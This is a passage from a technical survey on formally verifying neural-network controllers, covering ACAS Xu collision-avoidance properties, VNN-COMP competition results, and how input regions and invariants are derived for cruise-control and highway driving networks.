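Another possible reason is that the region leaves both angles free, so it includes intruders directly ahead. The own aircraft flies at 1,145 ft/s or more and would reach such an intruder in 44 to 56 seconds, so turning away may be sensible despite the distance. If a query restricted to intruders behind the aircraft also returned SAT, the behaviour would be harder to defend.

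One of the 2017 verdicts on property 2 was probably wrong. Katz and colleagues reported that the property held on one of their 36 networks, but in 2026 tools proved it on two of them. Five tools proved it on the network for weak right with 5 seconds left, and six proved it on the network for strong left with 1 second left. Reluplex's floating-point arithmetic could have produced a false counterexample, although running the network on the returned input would normally expose one.

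Property 1 uses the same region, but the 2026 tools proved it on all 45 networks, including the four on which Reluplex had timed out. So in this region the score of "clear of conflict" never exceeds 1,500, even on networks where it can be the worst of the five scores.

### A fault in one network

In property 8, the intruder is behind and to the right, flying in roughly the same direction, with 100 seconds left before vertical separation is lost. The network had previously advised a weak left turn and should either continue with it or report "clear of conflict". The counterexample to this property is the disagreement with the lookup table mentioned earlier, which Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix.

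The SAT answer for this region was more useful than the one for property 2, even though the region is more than five times as large. The developers could judge the counterexample against the lookup table, which was an independent standard, and the property took the previous advisory into account. For property 2, they had to decide afterwards whether the behaviour was wrong.

The competition still uses a network with this fault. In 2026 α,β-CROWN found a counterexample to property 8 in 0.32 seconds. If the developers retrained the network, the benchmark doesn't use the retrained version.

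### The whole input space

Property 7 is that the network for 100 seconds of vertical separation, with a previous advisory of clear of conflict, never advises a strong turn. Katz and colleagues tried to check it over the entire input space, but Reluplex timed out. The 2026 results show that the property is false. α,β-CROWN returned a counterexample in 0.37 seconds, and five other tools also found one.

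Seven of the thirteen tools did not, including SuperSimple, which found counterexamples for 38 of the benchmark's 47 SAT queries. This suggests that the network advises strong turns only in small or awkwardly placed parts of the space, although a failed search is weak evidence.

Reluplex timed out on five queries. Property 1 turned out to be true in four of them, and property 7 turned out to be false in the other, so a timeout did not reliably indicate the answer.

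A SAT result over the whole input space means the property doesn't hold everywhere, but it shows little else. The region includes a distance of zero, where the direction to the intruder is undefined, and combinations of speed and angle that may never occur in flight. A developer needs to know whether the strong turns appear in realistic encounters, and can't determine this from a single counterexample.

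One way to find out is to compute every input that violates the property. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (Yang, Tran and colleagues, 2020) develops a method for this and tests it on ACAS Xu. The method starts with the input region as a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and passes it through the network one unit at a time. A unit switches between active and inactive where its value before the ReLU is zero, and the points where this happens form a flat cut through the input region. If the polytope has corners on both sides of the cut, the method splits it in two. Otherwise the unit is always active or always inactive on the whole piece.

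On each final piece P, the network is linear, so its output is Mx + c for some matrix M and vector c. The method stores P, M and c together. It then finds the part of each piece where the output breaks the property. The union of these parts is the complete set of counterexamples.

Cutting the polytopes takes the most computation, so Yang and colleagues also record which corners, edges and larger faces belong to one another. The method can then divide a polytope without reconstructing it from its inequalities. They report that the method was much faster than Reluplex, Marabou and another exact tool, NNV, which can also construct complete sets of counterexamples.

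Methods that work with corners suit ACAS Xu because it has only five inputs. A five-dimensional box has 32 corners, whereas a box around an image with 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴. The number of pieces can still become large on a region as wide as property 7's.

### From ten days to ten minutes

Reluplex spent about ten days of running time on the 166 queries it settled, not counting the timeouts. In 2026, Vibecheck solved all 186 competition queries in roughly ten minutes. Its developers at Stony Brook University created it over two months with an AI coding assistant, and it came second overall. For the properties that involve a single network, the times compare as follows:

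| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | Vibecheck, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.4 hours | 5.9 s |
| 6 | 50 hours | 8.4 s |
| 7 | Timeout | 1.5 s |
| 8 | 11 hours | 1.3 s |
| 9 | 28 hours | 4.8 s |
| 10 | 5.5 hours | 4.6 s |

Vibecheck ran on a machine with a graphics processor, which accounts for some of the gain. Its longest listed time was 18 seconds, for property 2 on the network for weak right with 5 seconds left.

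These runs also suggest that larger regions are harder to verify. SuperSimple, which never splits, succeeded on 54 of the 84 true cases of properties 3 and 4, but on none of the 45 for property 1, whose region is about 8,000 times as large as property 3's. Reluplex averaged 37,000 splits per network on property 1 and 1,240 on property 3.

But property 5 has a smaller region than property 3, and Reluplex needed almost 59,000 splits for it. Much of the difference seems to come from the network. Property 5 uses the network for clear of conflict and 0 seconds, and Vibecheck also took longest on that network when checking property 3, at 5.9 seconds. The right advice can also change over short distances near an intruder, so a small region there may be harder to verify than a large one far away.

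### What a solved benchmark is still good for

All ten verdicts are now public, so the benchmark is more useful for judging tools than for learning about the networks. For example, *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks* (Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo, 2023) uses ACAS Xu to compare three new algorithms with earlier ones. Its main result is that its exact method improved on the best published results, especially those of other methods that compute output sets.

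To compare verification tools, the organisers of VNN-COMP run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. They allow six hours in total for each benchmark, so an ACAS Xu query may take at most 116 seconds. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scores zero. If tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample.

Under these rules, a guess has a positive expected score, 10p − 150(1 − p), only if its probability p of being correct is above 93.75%. A program that printed UNSAT for every ACAS Xu query would be right 139 times and wrong 47 times, and would score −5,660.

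The known verdicts also help locate bugs. In 2026 the tool ACT received penalties on three ACAS Xu queries, which, judging by their position, are properties 5, 9 and 10. Each requires one particular advisory to score best, so a violation means that at least one of the four others scores at least as well. All three errors involve this kind of "or" condition, which gives the developers a place to start looking.

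ACAS Xu has little room left to measure progress. Three tools solved every query and three more missed only two or three, so the benchmark no longer separates the best tools. SuperSimple's developer suggests that a benchmark is largely solved once such a simple tool can handle almost all of it. SuperSimple reached only 49.5% on ACAS Xu, so the benchmark does not meet that standard, and it can still show whether a new tool handles splitting properly.

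Developers can also tune a tool to these 186 queries without making it better at others, because the networks and properties have been available since 2017. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, participants had to choose their tools' settings before the final test sets became public, but this offers little protection against such tuning. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, entered ACAS Xu in 2024 and came third overall. That line of tools began with these networks, so its developers have had years to adapt it to them.

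Checking the same ten properties again adds almost nothing to what we know about the networks unless it corrects an earlier verdict, as happened with property 2. We can still learn more from other tests. For instance, researchers have tested how far an input can move before the advice changes, and have followed the aircraft over whole flight paths.

The 2026 competition added two sets of 50 queries based on ACAS Xu, both of which require the new VNN-LIB 2.0 format. One, "monotonic", appears from its name to check whether a score moves in a single direction as an input changes. All 50 of its queries were SAT, so it tests how well tools find counterexamples but not how well they construct proofs. The other, "isomorphic", had 46 UNSAT and 4 SAT answers. Only α,β-CROWN solved all 50, while PyRAT solved 40, Vibecheck 38 and CORA 32. PyRAT and Vibecheck had tied with α,β-CROWN on the original ten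 properties.

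## Road traffic: position ranges and speed bands for pairs of vehicles

In the aircraft properties, the limits on each input were independent of the other inputs. In road traffic they seldom can be, because a sensible limit on the gap changes with the speed, as it did for the braking controller. People who verify driving networks therefore often need more than a single box.

### From a situation to bounds

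Prebet and colleagues verified networks that drive a car along one lane by choosing to brake, idle or accelerate. The inputs describe up to five cars with five numbers each: a flag for whether the car is present, its position and speed along the road, and its position and speed across it. The other cars' positions and speeds are relative to the controlled car's. The network receives positions divided by 200 m and speeds divided by 80 m/s.

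Suppose a user wants to check the network when its car is catching up with a slower one. The situation translates into these bounds:

| Quantity | Situation | Network input |
|---|---|---|
| Own speed | 25 to 30 m/s | 0.3125 to 0.375 |
| Distance to the car ahead | 30 to 50 m | 0.15 to 0.25 |
| Relative speed of the car ahead | −10 to −5 m/s | −0.125 to −0.0625 |
| Car ahead present | Yes | 1 |
| Position and speed across the road | 0 | 0 |

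The distance is between one reference point on each car. Cars in this model are 5 m long, so they touch when the distance is 5 m, not 0.

A presence flag is either 0 or 1, but a box that allows both values also allows 0.5, a half-present car that never occurs in use. Verifiers commonly take a convex region, as in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), and a convex region that contains two points also contains every point on the line between them. The simplest remedy is to run a separate query for each setting of the flags. Four other cars give 16 settings, or five if the cars always fill the slots in order.

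Some networks have no flag to indicate whether there is a car ahead. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, trained cruise-control networks that receive a distance of 150 m and a relative speed of zero when the road ahead is empty. A car 150 m ahead at equal speed produces the same inputs, so no query can treat the two cases differently.

If the vehicles can turn, the region also needs a range of headings. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a vehicle by two position coordinates, its heading, its forward and sideways speeds, and the rate at which it turns, with a lower and an upper bound on each. The heading range usually needs to be narrow, because a car travelling at 30 m/s and pointing 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) away from the lane direction drifts sideways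 at 1.5 m/s.

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes highway scenes by the car's current lane, the distance to the nearest vehicle in a lane, and whether a vehicle is alongside. It uses these conditions to explain a shield, which is a program that blocks unsafe actions during driving. In this case, the shield keeps vehicles at least 20 m apart. A verifier could also use these conditions to define an input region.

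### Conditions that link two inputs

Relative coordinates make it easy to write down a gap, but they make other facts harder to express. In Demarchi and colleagues' study, the car's own speed v ranges from 0 to 50 m/s and the relative speed r from −50 to 50 m/s, so the speed of the car ahead, v + r, ranges from −50 to 100 m/s. In a quarter of this box the car ahead is driving backwards, and in another quarter it is going faster than 50 m/s (180 km/h). A proof for the whole box still covers the realistic half, but a counterexample may have the car ahead driving backwards.

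The linear inequalities 0 ≤ v + r and v + r ≤ 50 remove the unwanted half of the box and leave a polytope, which many verifiers accept. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), for instance, allows the region to be a box or a polytope. A rule about time headway, the time a car needs to cover the gap in front of it, is also linear. "Less than 1.5 seconds behind" means D < 1.5v, where D is the distance.

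If a tool accepts only boxes, the user can still specify a slanted region in v and D by changing the coordinates. Let m = D − 1.5v be the distance to spare. A fixed linear layer in front of the network computes D = m + 1.5v, so the user can enter the region as a box on v and m. The cruise-control network in *Closing the Loop* (2026) has a fixed layer of this kind, which computes the gap and the relative speed from the two cars' absolute positions and speeds.

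Another option is to cover the region with several boxes, as with the braking controller's curved region. The headway rule D ≤ 1.5v for speeds from 0 to 50 m/s gives a triangle, and the smallest box around it has twice its area. With k boxes, each covering an equal share of the speed range, the excess area is 1/k of the triangle's, so ten boxes add 10% and a hundred add 1%. If a second, unrelated pair of inputs also needs ten boxes, covering both pairs together takes a hundred.

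Researchers also divide regions for other reasons. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) checks the state space of a control system box by box. For a camera-based steering network, *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) divides a range of disturbances into 16 parts to tighten the bounds, because with four parts one bound was 1.07 times the tolerance.

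Recording how inputs depend on each other can make the description of a region much larger. Fan and colleagues compute where vehicles can go next, and compare bounds on each quantity with star sets, which also record linear conditions between quantities. They say the bounds take tens of numbers and the star sets around 100,000, and they chose the bounds for speed.

### How fast the network moves left when a car is there

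One of the first traffic regions was very simple. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, from 2017, examines the highway motion predictor with 84 inputs mentioned earlier. The inputs cover the car's own recent speeds, the nearest vehicle in each direction and the state of the road. The output is a probability distribution over actions, each with a sideways velocity and a forward acceleration. The researchers restricted the inputs to states with a vehicle on the left. They took the mean of the distribution as the suggested action and computed the largest leftward velocity it could have.

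| Network | Largest leftward velocity | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10 | 0.69 m/s | 5.4 s |
| 4 × 20 | 0.47 m/s | 9.2 min |
| 4 × 25 | 2.11 m/s | 28 s |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 m/s | 10.8 min |
| 4 × 50 | 1.73 m/s | 3.7 h |
| 4 × 60 | Timeout | – |
| 4 × 60, test of 3 m/s | Never above 3 m/s | 3.1 h |

The researchers trained all the networks on the same data, after checking that it contained no such risky moves. Clean data evidently did not determine how the networks behave across the whole region. With a limit of 1 m/s, the two smallest networks would pass and the next three would fail.

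Two cars side by side in the middle of 3.5 m lanes have roughly 1.7 m between them. Moving sideways at 0.47 m/s, one car would close that gap in 3.6 seconds, which leaves time for a correction. At 2.11 m/s it would take 0.8 seconds. At 3 m/s, the bound proved for the largest network, it would take less than 0.6 seconds, so the proof is correct but offers little reassurance.

The mean can also hide a dangerous suggestion. A distribution that puts 80% of its weight on staying in lane and 20% on moving left at 2.5 m/s has a mean of only 0.5 m/s. But the figures may be too pessimistic, because only one traffic condition constrains the region. If the remaining inputs vary freely, the maximum may come from a combination of inputs that never occurs on a road.

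### Maximising an output or testing a threshold

The method behind the table turns the network into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU unit has input s, output z and known bounds l ≤ s ≤ u on either side of zero. A variable δ that can only be 0 or 1 records whether the unit is active, and four inequalities fix the output:

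z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ uδ, z ≤ s − l(1 − δ).

The constraints force z = s when δ = 1 and z = 0 when δ = 0. A presence flag can also be a 0-or-1 variable, which rules out half-present cars without separate queries.

A solver can then maximise the leftward velocity. It tracks the largest velocity it has found on an actual input and an upper limit it has proved for the whole region, and it finishes when the two meet. A threshold test can stop much sooner. The solver can prove that the velocity never exceeds 3 m/s by lowering the upper limit to 3 m/s, without finding the true maximum, or disprove it by finding one input that gives a higher velocity.

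The same difference exists in current tools. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how α,β-CROWN uses branch and bound. A threshold test can drop a piece once its upper bound falls below the threshold, but a maximisation has to keep it open until its bound falls below the best value found so far. Pieces close to the maximum take the longest.

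In return, readers can compare a maximum, such as the 0.47 m/s in the table, with any limit they choose. The 3 m/s proof doesn't show whether the largest network would also meet a limit of 2 m/s.

### Will two curved paths collide?

The other early study, *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017), trained a network to predict whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. Its six inputs are the vehicles' relative position in two directions, the second vehicle's speed and starting direction, and the turning rate of each vehicle. Ehlers scaled the turning rates to between −1 and 1 and the other inputs to between 0 and 1. Ehlers then used simulation to label 3,000 random cases, half of which were collisions.

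Ehlers then measured how far the inputs could move before the prediction changed, much as Katz and colleagues did for the aircraft networks. Each region was a box of radius ε around one of the first 100 cases. Ehlers used bisection to find, to within 0.002, the largest ε between 0 and 0.05 that kept the prediction the same throughout the box. Halving 0.05 five times gives about 0.0016, so each case took five queries and the 100 cases took 500.

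These regions are small even at ε = 0.05, where a box covers a tenth of the range of four inputs and a twentieth of the range of the other two, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ of the input space. The same ε also represents different physical amounts for different inputs, because a shift of 0.05 in position is not physically comparable to a shift of 0.05 in turning rate.

The simulated vehicles are circles with a safety margin around them. Ehlers discarded every case in which the margins overlapped but the vehicles did not touch, so either output is acceptable there. Discarding these cases prevents almost identical cases from having opposite labels, which makes the task easier to learn. In 86 of 100 attempts, training produced a network that classified every example correctly.

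Boxes around the remaining cases can still reach into the discarded band. Suppose two vehicles collide when their centres come within 2 m, and only their margins overlap between 2 and 3 m. A box around a collision at 1.9 m might extend to cases at 2.4 m. A network that switches to "no collision" at 2.2 m gives SAT on this box and one that switches at 2.8 m gives UNSAT, but both are acceptable under the training rule. If the box extended to 3.2 m, UNSAT would mean that the network predicts a collision for vehicles that pass at a safe distance. A user could avoid this by leaving the band out of the region, but the band's edge depends on where two curved paths come closest and is not linear in the six inputs.

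Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, report that 172 of the 500 queries are SAT and 328 are UNSAT. They also estimated what fraction of each box violates the property. In 8 of the 172 SAT cases, they found no violation in ten billion random samples per box. This puts the violating fraction below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ with 95% confidence, but does not show that it is zero.

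Webb and colleagues found counterexamples in all 172 boxes by sampling in stages. They drew 10,000 points, kept the tenth that came closest to a violation, copied them, and moved the copies at random without letting any fall back past the cutoff for that tenth. They repeated this until some points violated the property. If this takes four full stages, the violating fraction is around 0.1⁴, or one in ten thousand. A typical run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. For the UNSAT boxes, the method estimates the fraction as zero but doesn't prove that there are no violations.

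Such tiny violations arise partly because bisection keeps moving towards the ε at which the answer changes. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) notes that some of the queries lie extremely close to the boundary between SAT and UNSAT, so they test a solver's accuracy. In its experiments, a commercial optimiser given the problem directly returned several incorrect counterexamples. Speed was no longer an obstacle by then, as most solvers settled all 500 queries when given about ten seconds for each.

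Other researchers have since used the same task. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) applies it to groups of decision trees, with ten times as much training data. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) retrains a small network using counterexamples in boxes with a fixed radius of 0.05. Where such a box extends into the near-miss band, the repair may push the network towards one answer in cases that Ehlers deliberately left open.

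### Near and far in cruise control

Demarchi and colleagues' cruise-control study uses a region with a slanted edge. Their networks imitate an existing controller and output an acceleration. The inputs are the vehicle's own speed v and the relative speed r, with the ranges given above, and the distance D, from 0 to 150 m. The researchers used their own tool, NeVer2, to check three networks on three properties. All three networks satisfied the first property, that the acceleration stays between −3 and 1 m/s² over the entire box.

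The other two properties divide the box by distance. In the results they report, the dividing line is D = 1.5r + 5, where 1.5 seconds is the minimum headway and 5 m is a buffer. If the car ahead is nearer than this by at least a tolerance ε, the network must not accelerate. If it is farther away by at least ε, the network must not brake. The exact runs gave these verdicts:

| Hidden units | Near, ε = 0 | Far, ε = 0 | Near, ε = 20 m | Far, ε = 20 m |
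|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 10 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| 50, 40 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 20, 20, 20, 10 | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails |

NeVer2 also has faster, approximate settings. These print "False" whenever they cannot prove a property, so "False" does not necessarily mean that the property is violated. For the third network in the near region with ε = 20, all three approximate settings printed "False", but the exact run then proved the property.

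The failures at ε = 0 are unsurprising, because the near and far regions then share a boundary on which the network must neither accelerate nor brake. A trained network is very unlikely to output exactly zero along that whole boundary.

A tolerance of 20 m removes this conflict by leaving out a band 40 m wide, but it also shrinks the near region from 14% of the box to 8%. The region's upper limit becomes 1.5r − 15, which is negative when r is below 10 m/s. The region therefore excludes cars at similar speeds, even one 3 m ahead at equal speed, and the proof for the third network does not cover ordinary driving in a line of traffic.

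Demarchi and colleagues define the safe distance as the headway times the car's own speed v, but their formula for the region uses the relative speed r instead. If a car doing 30 m/s is 10 m behind one doing 10 m/s, the distance should by definition be at least 1.5 × 30 + 5 = 50 m, so the car ahead is much too close. In the formula, r is −20, which puts the dividing line at −25 m, so the car ahead counts as far away even with the 20 m tolerance. The property would then forbid braking just before a crash.

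The actual runs may have used a different sign for r. The smallest network satisfied the far property at ε = 20, but a network that imitates a working cruise control should have failed it if the region included cases like this one. If r was positive for approaching cars, the dividing line in the example is at 35 m and the verdicts make more sense. Until someone checks the files, "holds" in the table cannot count as evidence that a network keeps a safe distance.

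### Counterexamples by the thousand

Prebet and colleagues (2025) used a region with a curved edge, which they took from a proof about braking distances. In this region, both cars drive at 0 to 40 m/s and the car behind still has room to stop. The property holds if the network chooses an action that leaves the car behind enough room to stop. Their tool, NCubeV, can list every part of a region where a property fails.

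For the first network, it listed 14,917 such parts in 3.6 hours. The researchers then ran simulations from an example input in these parts. They recorded 538 crashes when the simulator's usual driver controlled the car ahead, and braking would have prevented all of them. When the car ahead made an emergency stop, they recorded 3,593 crashes.

A second, smaller network, trained on data with more hard braking, had no crashes in 1,000 simulated runs in which the car ahead braked hard. NCubeV still found 11,059 parts of the region where this network fails, and simulations from these parts produced 4,852 crashes with the usual driver and 8,713 with emergency stops. The drop from 14,917 to 11,059 doesn't show that the second network is safer, because the number of parts also depends on the network's size and on how the tool divides the region.

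The second check included up to three additional cars and another constraint linking inputs. Each of these cars had to be faster than the car behind it, so that the car directly ahead would not run into anything. This linear condition is easy to state, but it excludes traffic bunching up ahead, so even an UNSAT answer would not have covered a driver approaching the end of a queue.

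## Deriving the region from a safety proof

The curved region in the highway study came from a proof, whereas most of the regions so far came from somebody's judgement about which situations matter. Prebet and colleagues first worked out the states in which a car can still avoid a crash whatever the car ahead does, and then checked whether the network acts safely in all of them.

Deriving the region from a safety proof avoids two problems with choosing it by hand. A region that is too large includes states in which a crash is already unavoidable, so a counterexample there is not evidence against the network. The vehicle may soon leave a region that is too small, and the proof then no longer applies. From any state in the derived region, at least one action keeps the vehicle inside.

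An invariant is a condition that, once true, stays true while the system runs. If the invariant holds at the start and rules out a crash, and every action of the network preserves it, the vehicle never crashes. A query about a single decision can therefore establish safety for a trip of any length.

### A car on a line

Prebet and colleagues explain the idea with a car at position p on a line, which has to stay at p > 0. The controller sets the velocity v directly and runs again after at most T seconds. If v is negative, the lowest position the car can reach before the next decision is p + Tv. If v is zero or positive, the car never gets below p. The requirement on the network is therefore

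p > 0 implies p + Tv > 0.

The left side is the input region and the right side is the property.

Suppose the network computes v = 1 − 2p. If T = 0.5, then p + Tv = 0.5 for every p, so the answer is UNSAT. The car's position starts positive and stays positive until the next decision, when the car is in the region again and the same argument applies. If T = 1, then p + Tv = 1 − p, and the property fails whenever p ≥ 1. At p = 2, for example, the network chooses a velocity of −3, which would put the car at −1 a second later. The two cases use the same network and region and differ only in the assumption about the controller's timing.

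A proof on a hand-written box, such as p between 0 and 10, would support the same argument only if someone also showed that the car never goes past 10.

### From a vehicle model to a query

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turned this into a general method called VerSAILLE. Their main example is a cruise control that follows a car travelling at constant speed. The method has five steps:

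1. Model the vehicle as a loop. The controller picks an acceleration, the gap and the relative speed then change according to differential equations for at most T seconds, and the loop repeats. Differential dynamic logic is a logic for reasoning about programs of this kind.
2. Write a control envelope, a rule that lists the allowed actions in each state. The cruise control may always brake fully. It may do something else only if it could still brake in time at the next decision.
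3. Prove, with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that no choice of allowed actions leads to a crash. The proof needs an invariant. Here it is that the gap p is positive and p ≥ v²/(2B), where v is the relative speed and B is the braking strength.
4. Derive a monitor, a formula that takes a state and an action and is true only if the envelope allows that action. A technique called ModelPlex does this automatically and proves the result correct.
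5. Ask a verifier for a state in which the invariant holds but the network's action makes the monitor false.

If the answer is UNSAT, the envelope allows everything the network does inside the invariant. The proof in step 3 covers every sequence of allowed actions, including the network's. To make this rigorous, Teuber and colleagues construct a program, written in the logic, that behaves exactly like the network, and show that each of the program's steps is also a possible step of the envelope. The first four steps don't involve the network's weights, so a developer who retrains the network only has to repeat the query.

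A SAT answer is less conclusive. The counterexample is a state in which the network takes an action outside the envelope. That action may lead to a crash only if the car ahead then behaves badly, and it may not be dangerous at all if the envelope is stricter than necessary. The network may also never reach that state in actual driving.

The method also lets users restrict the inputs to the ranges on which they trained the network, such as gaps of 0 to 100 in the cruise-control study. The theorem then covers the car only while the inputs stay within those ranges, so the guarantee no longer applies if the car ahead pulls away and the gap exceeds 100.

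### A derived region that is a box

A derived region can be very simple. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a car that has to stay on a straight road in a crosswind. In each time step, the wind speed changes by at most 1, and the car moves sideways by its sideways velocity plus the wind speed. A sensor measures the car's position to within 0.25. The network receives the current reading s and the previous reading r, and outputs a change c in the sideways velocity.

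The safety proof requires only that the network satisfy |c + 2s − r| < 1.25 whenever s and r both lie between −3.25 and 3.25. The region is a box and the property is linear, so an ordinary verifier can check this condition.

The number 3.25 follows from the equations of motion. Substituting c into them cancels most of the terms, and the car's next position depends on only four quantities:

- the change in wind speed, at most 1
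- twice the current sensor error, at most 0.5
- the previous sensor error, at most 0.25
- the network's deviation from r − 2s, less than 1.25

These add up to less than 3, so the car stays within 3 units of the centre. The sensor is off by at most 0.25, so the next reading is within 3.25 units of the centre and the network's next input is in the box again.

The calculation also shows a weakness in the model. The model limits how fast the wind changes but not how strong it becomes, so the theorem still holds if the wind grows without bound. The model car can match any wind because, unlike a real car, it has no maximum sideways velocity.

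### Curved regions and NCubeV

The cruise-control invariant p ≥ v²/(2B) has a curved edge for the same reason as the braking controller's region, and the monitor also contains squared terms. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a second method, Mosaic, which extends verifiers for linear conditions to polynomial ones. They implemented it in a tool called N3V in the 2024 paper and NCubeV in later work.

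The tool starts by adding straight-edged approximations to the curved conditions. In the cruise-control study B is 100, so at a closing speed of u the region requires a gap of at least u²/200. A crude approximation might require a gap of at least 0 for closing speeds up to 50, and at least 12.5 for speeds from 50 to 100. Like the boxes around the braking controller's curved region, this covers the whole region but also some extra points. At a closing speed of 80 the true minimum gap is 32, so a verifier could return a counterexample with a gap of 20, which is outside the region. The tool actually uses sloping lines, which fit better but still include some extra points.

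Next, Mosaic divides the input space into pieces that don't overlap, each with straight edges and its own list of forbidden outputs. An existing verifier, nnenum, searches each piece for those outputs. The conditions contain so many "and"s and "or"s that simply expanding them could have produced 39 trillion combinations for one aircraft network. Mosaic's division produced about 19,000 queries.

The last step removes false counterexamples. Each counterexample lies in a polytope on which every ReLU keeps its state, so the network is linear there. The tool gives this linear function and the original curved conditions to a solver for nonlinear arithmetic, which looks for a true violation inside the polytope. The solver handles only a few input variables instead of the whole network. If it finds no violation, the tool discards the polytope. With this check, the method is complete for ReLU networks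 and polynomial conditions.

On a cruise-control network with four layers of 64 units, the tool took 87 seconds and discarded 1,889 false polytopes. Without the straight-edged approximations, it took 228 seconds and discarded 5,658. Teuber and colleagues also gave the full problem to six general-purpose solvers. None produced an answer, although three ran for 12 hours.

The network chose unsafe actions on about 3% of its inputs. Teuber and colleagues retrained it twice, starting about 13% of the training runs inside the counterexample regions. The retrained network was safe except when the gap was below 0.08 and the relative speed was between −2 and 0.1, where they suggest an emergency brake as a backup. The paper gives no units, but in metres and seconds B = 100 would be about ten times the acceleration of gravity, so the study is better evidence for the method than for the safety of any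 real car.

### The highway study

Prebet and colleagues applied the method to a public challenge, the ABZ 2025 case study, which came with a written specification, a driving simulator called highway-env and some trained networks. Their proof covers two cars in one lane, with the controlled car either behind or ahead of the other, but they checked the networks only with the controlled car behind.

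Let x and v be the position and speed of the controlled car, and x′ and v′ those of the car ahead. The controlled car can always brake with at least strength b, the car ahead brakes with at most strength B, and b is no larger than B. Both cars have length L. The invariant is that the cars are at least L apart, that both speeds are between zero and the speed limit, and that

x + v²/(2b) + L < x′ + v′²/(2B).

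The two sides compare where the cars would stop if both braked now. The controlled car is assumed to brake as weakly as the model allows, and the car ahead as hard as it can. Because the car ahead brakes at least as hard as the controlled car, the gap is smallest either at the start or when the controlled car has stopped, so checking those two moments is enough. The paper writes braking as a negative acceleration, so the same terms have minus signs there.

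Each of the network's three actions needs a different distance, because after idling or accelerating the car must still be able to stop at the next decision. Suppose the controlled car is driving at 30 m/s behind a car at 20 m/s, both can brake at 5 m/s², both are 5 m long and decisions are 1 second apart. The distance between their reference points must then be greater than:

| Action | Distance (m) |
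|---|---|
| Brake | 55 |
| Idle | 85 |
| Accelerate at 5 m/s² | 120 |

Below 55 m the state is outside the region. Between 55 and 85 m the network must brake, and above 120 m it may do anything. The minimum distance for accelerating matches Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published formula for safe following distances, once the car's length is added. According to *Safety enforcement for autonomous vehicles using Asmeta*, another entry in the challenge, the specification suggests that formula.

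The region also contains states that most drivers would consider dangerous, such as a gap of 1 m between the bumpers when both cars travel at 30 m/s with equal brakes. The proof holds there because the controlled car can start braking immediately, so the network has to make it do so.

For traffic with up to five cars, Prebet and colleagues kept the two-car condition and added the assumption described earlier, that each of cars 3 to 5 is faster than the car behind it. The two-car proof does not cover a car ahead that stops by crashing.

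#### The specification and the simulator

The actions available to the networks supplied with the challenge differed from those in the specification. In the specification, braking always slows a moving car. In the simulator's default setting, braking lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, and a separate controller adjusts the car's speed towards that target. If a car is driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, braking lowers the target to 15 m/s and the car speeds up.

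A proof about the specified actions would therefore not have applied to the supplied networks. Prebet and colleagues switched the simulator's actions to direct braking, idling and accelerating, and trained a new network with two layers of 256 units.

The controlled car had no crashes in 1,000 simulated runs with the simulator's usual traffic. When the car ahead braked hard and the controlled car could count on only the weaker braking strength, it crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. All of these runs started inside the invariant, where the proof shows that a crash is avoidable.

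Training did little to teach the network this. The other cars followed a model designed for studying traffic congestion and rarely braked hard. The simulator also always gave the controlled car its full braking power, although the specification allows for less. Prebet and colleagues suspect that the simulator started runs from only a small part of the possible states.

#### A second network

For the next attempt, they started 80% of the training runs inside the invariant and gave the other cars a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop at each decision. They also assumed that both cars always brake at 5 m/s² and reduced the network to two layers of 16 units to speed up verification.

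| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Cars in the verification | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Crashes in 1,000 runs with hard braking ahead | 996 | 0 |
| Verification time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found from them, usual traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found from them, emergency stop ahead | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The two results for hard braking are not directly comparable. The second network was tested with full braking power and the first without it, so some of the improvement comes from an easier test. The simulations in the last two rows were deliberately started from counterexamples, so their results are not crash rates.

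The second network's crash-free test is consistent with the verification result. Zero crashes in 1,000 runs puts the crash rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but only for starting states and traffic like those in the test. NCubeV searched the whole region, including states that the test rarely or never produced.

Teuber and colleagues found a similar gap with a simulated airship that had to avoid obstacles in gusty wind. Their network flew the airship for 30,000 time steps without a crash, but verification found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The dangerous sequences of gusts were too rare to appear in the simulation.

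#### Crashes caused by the time step

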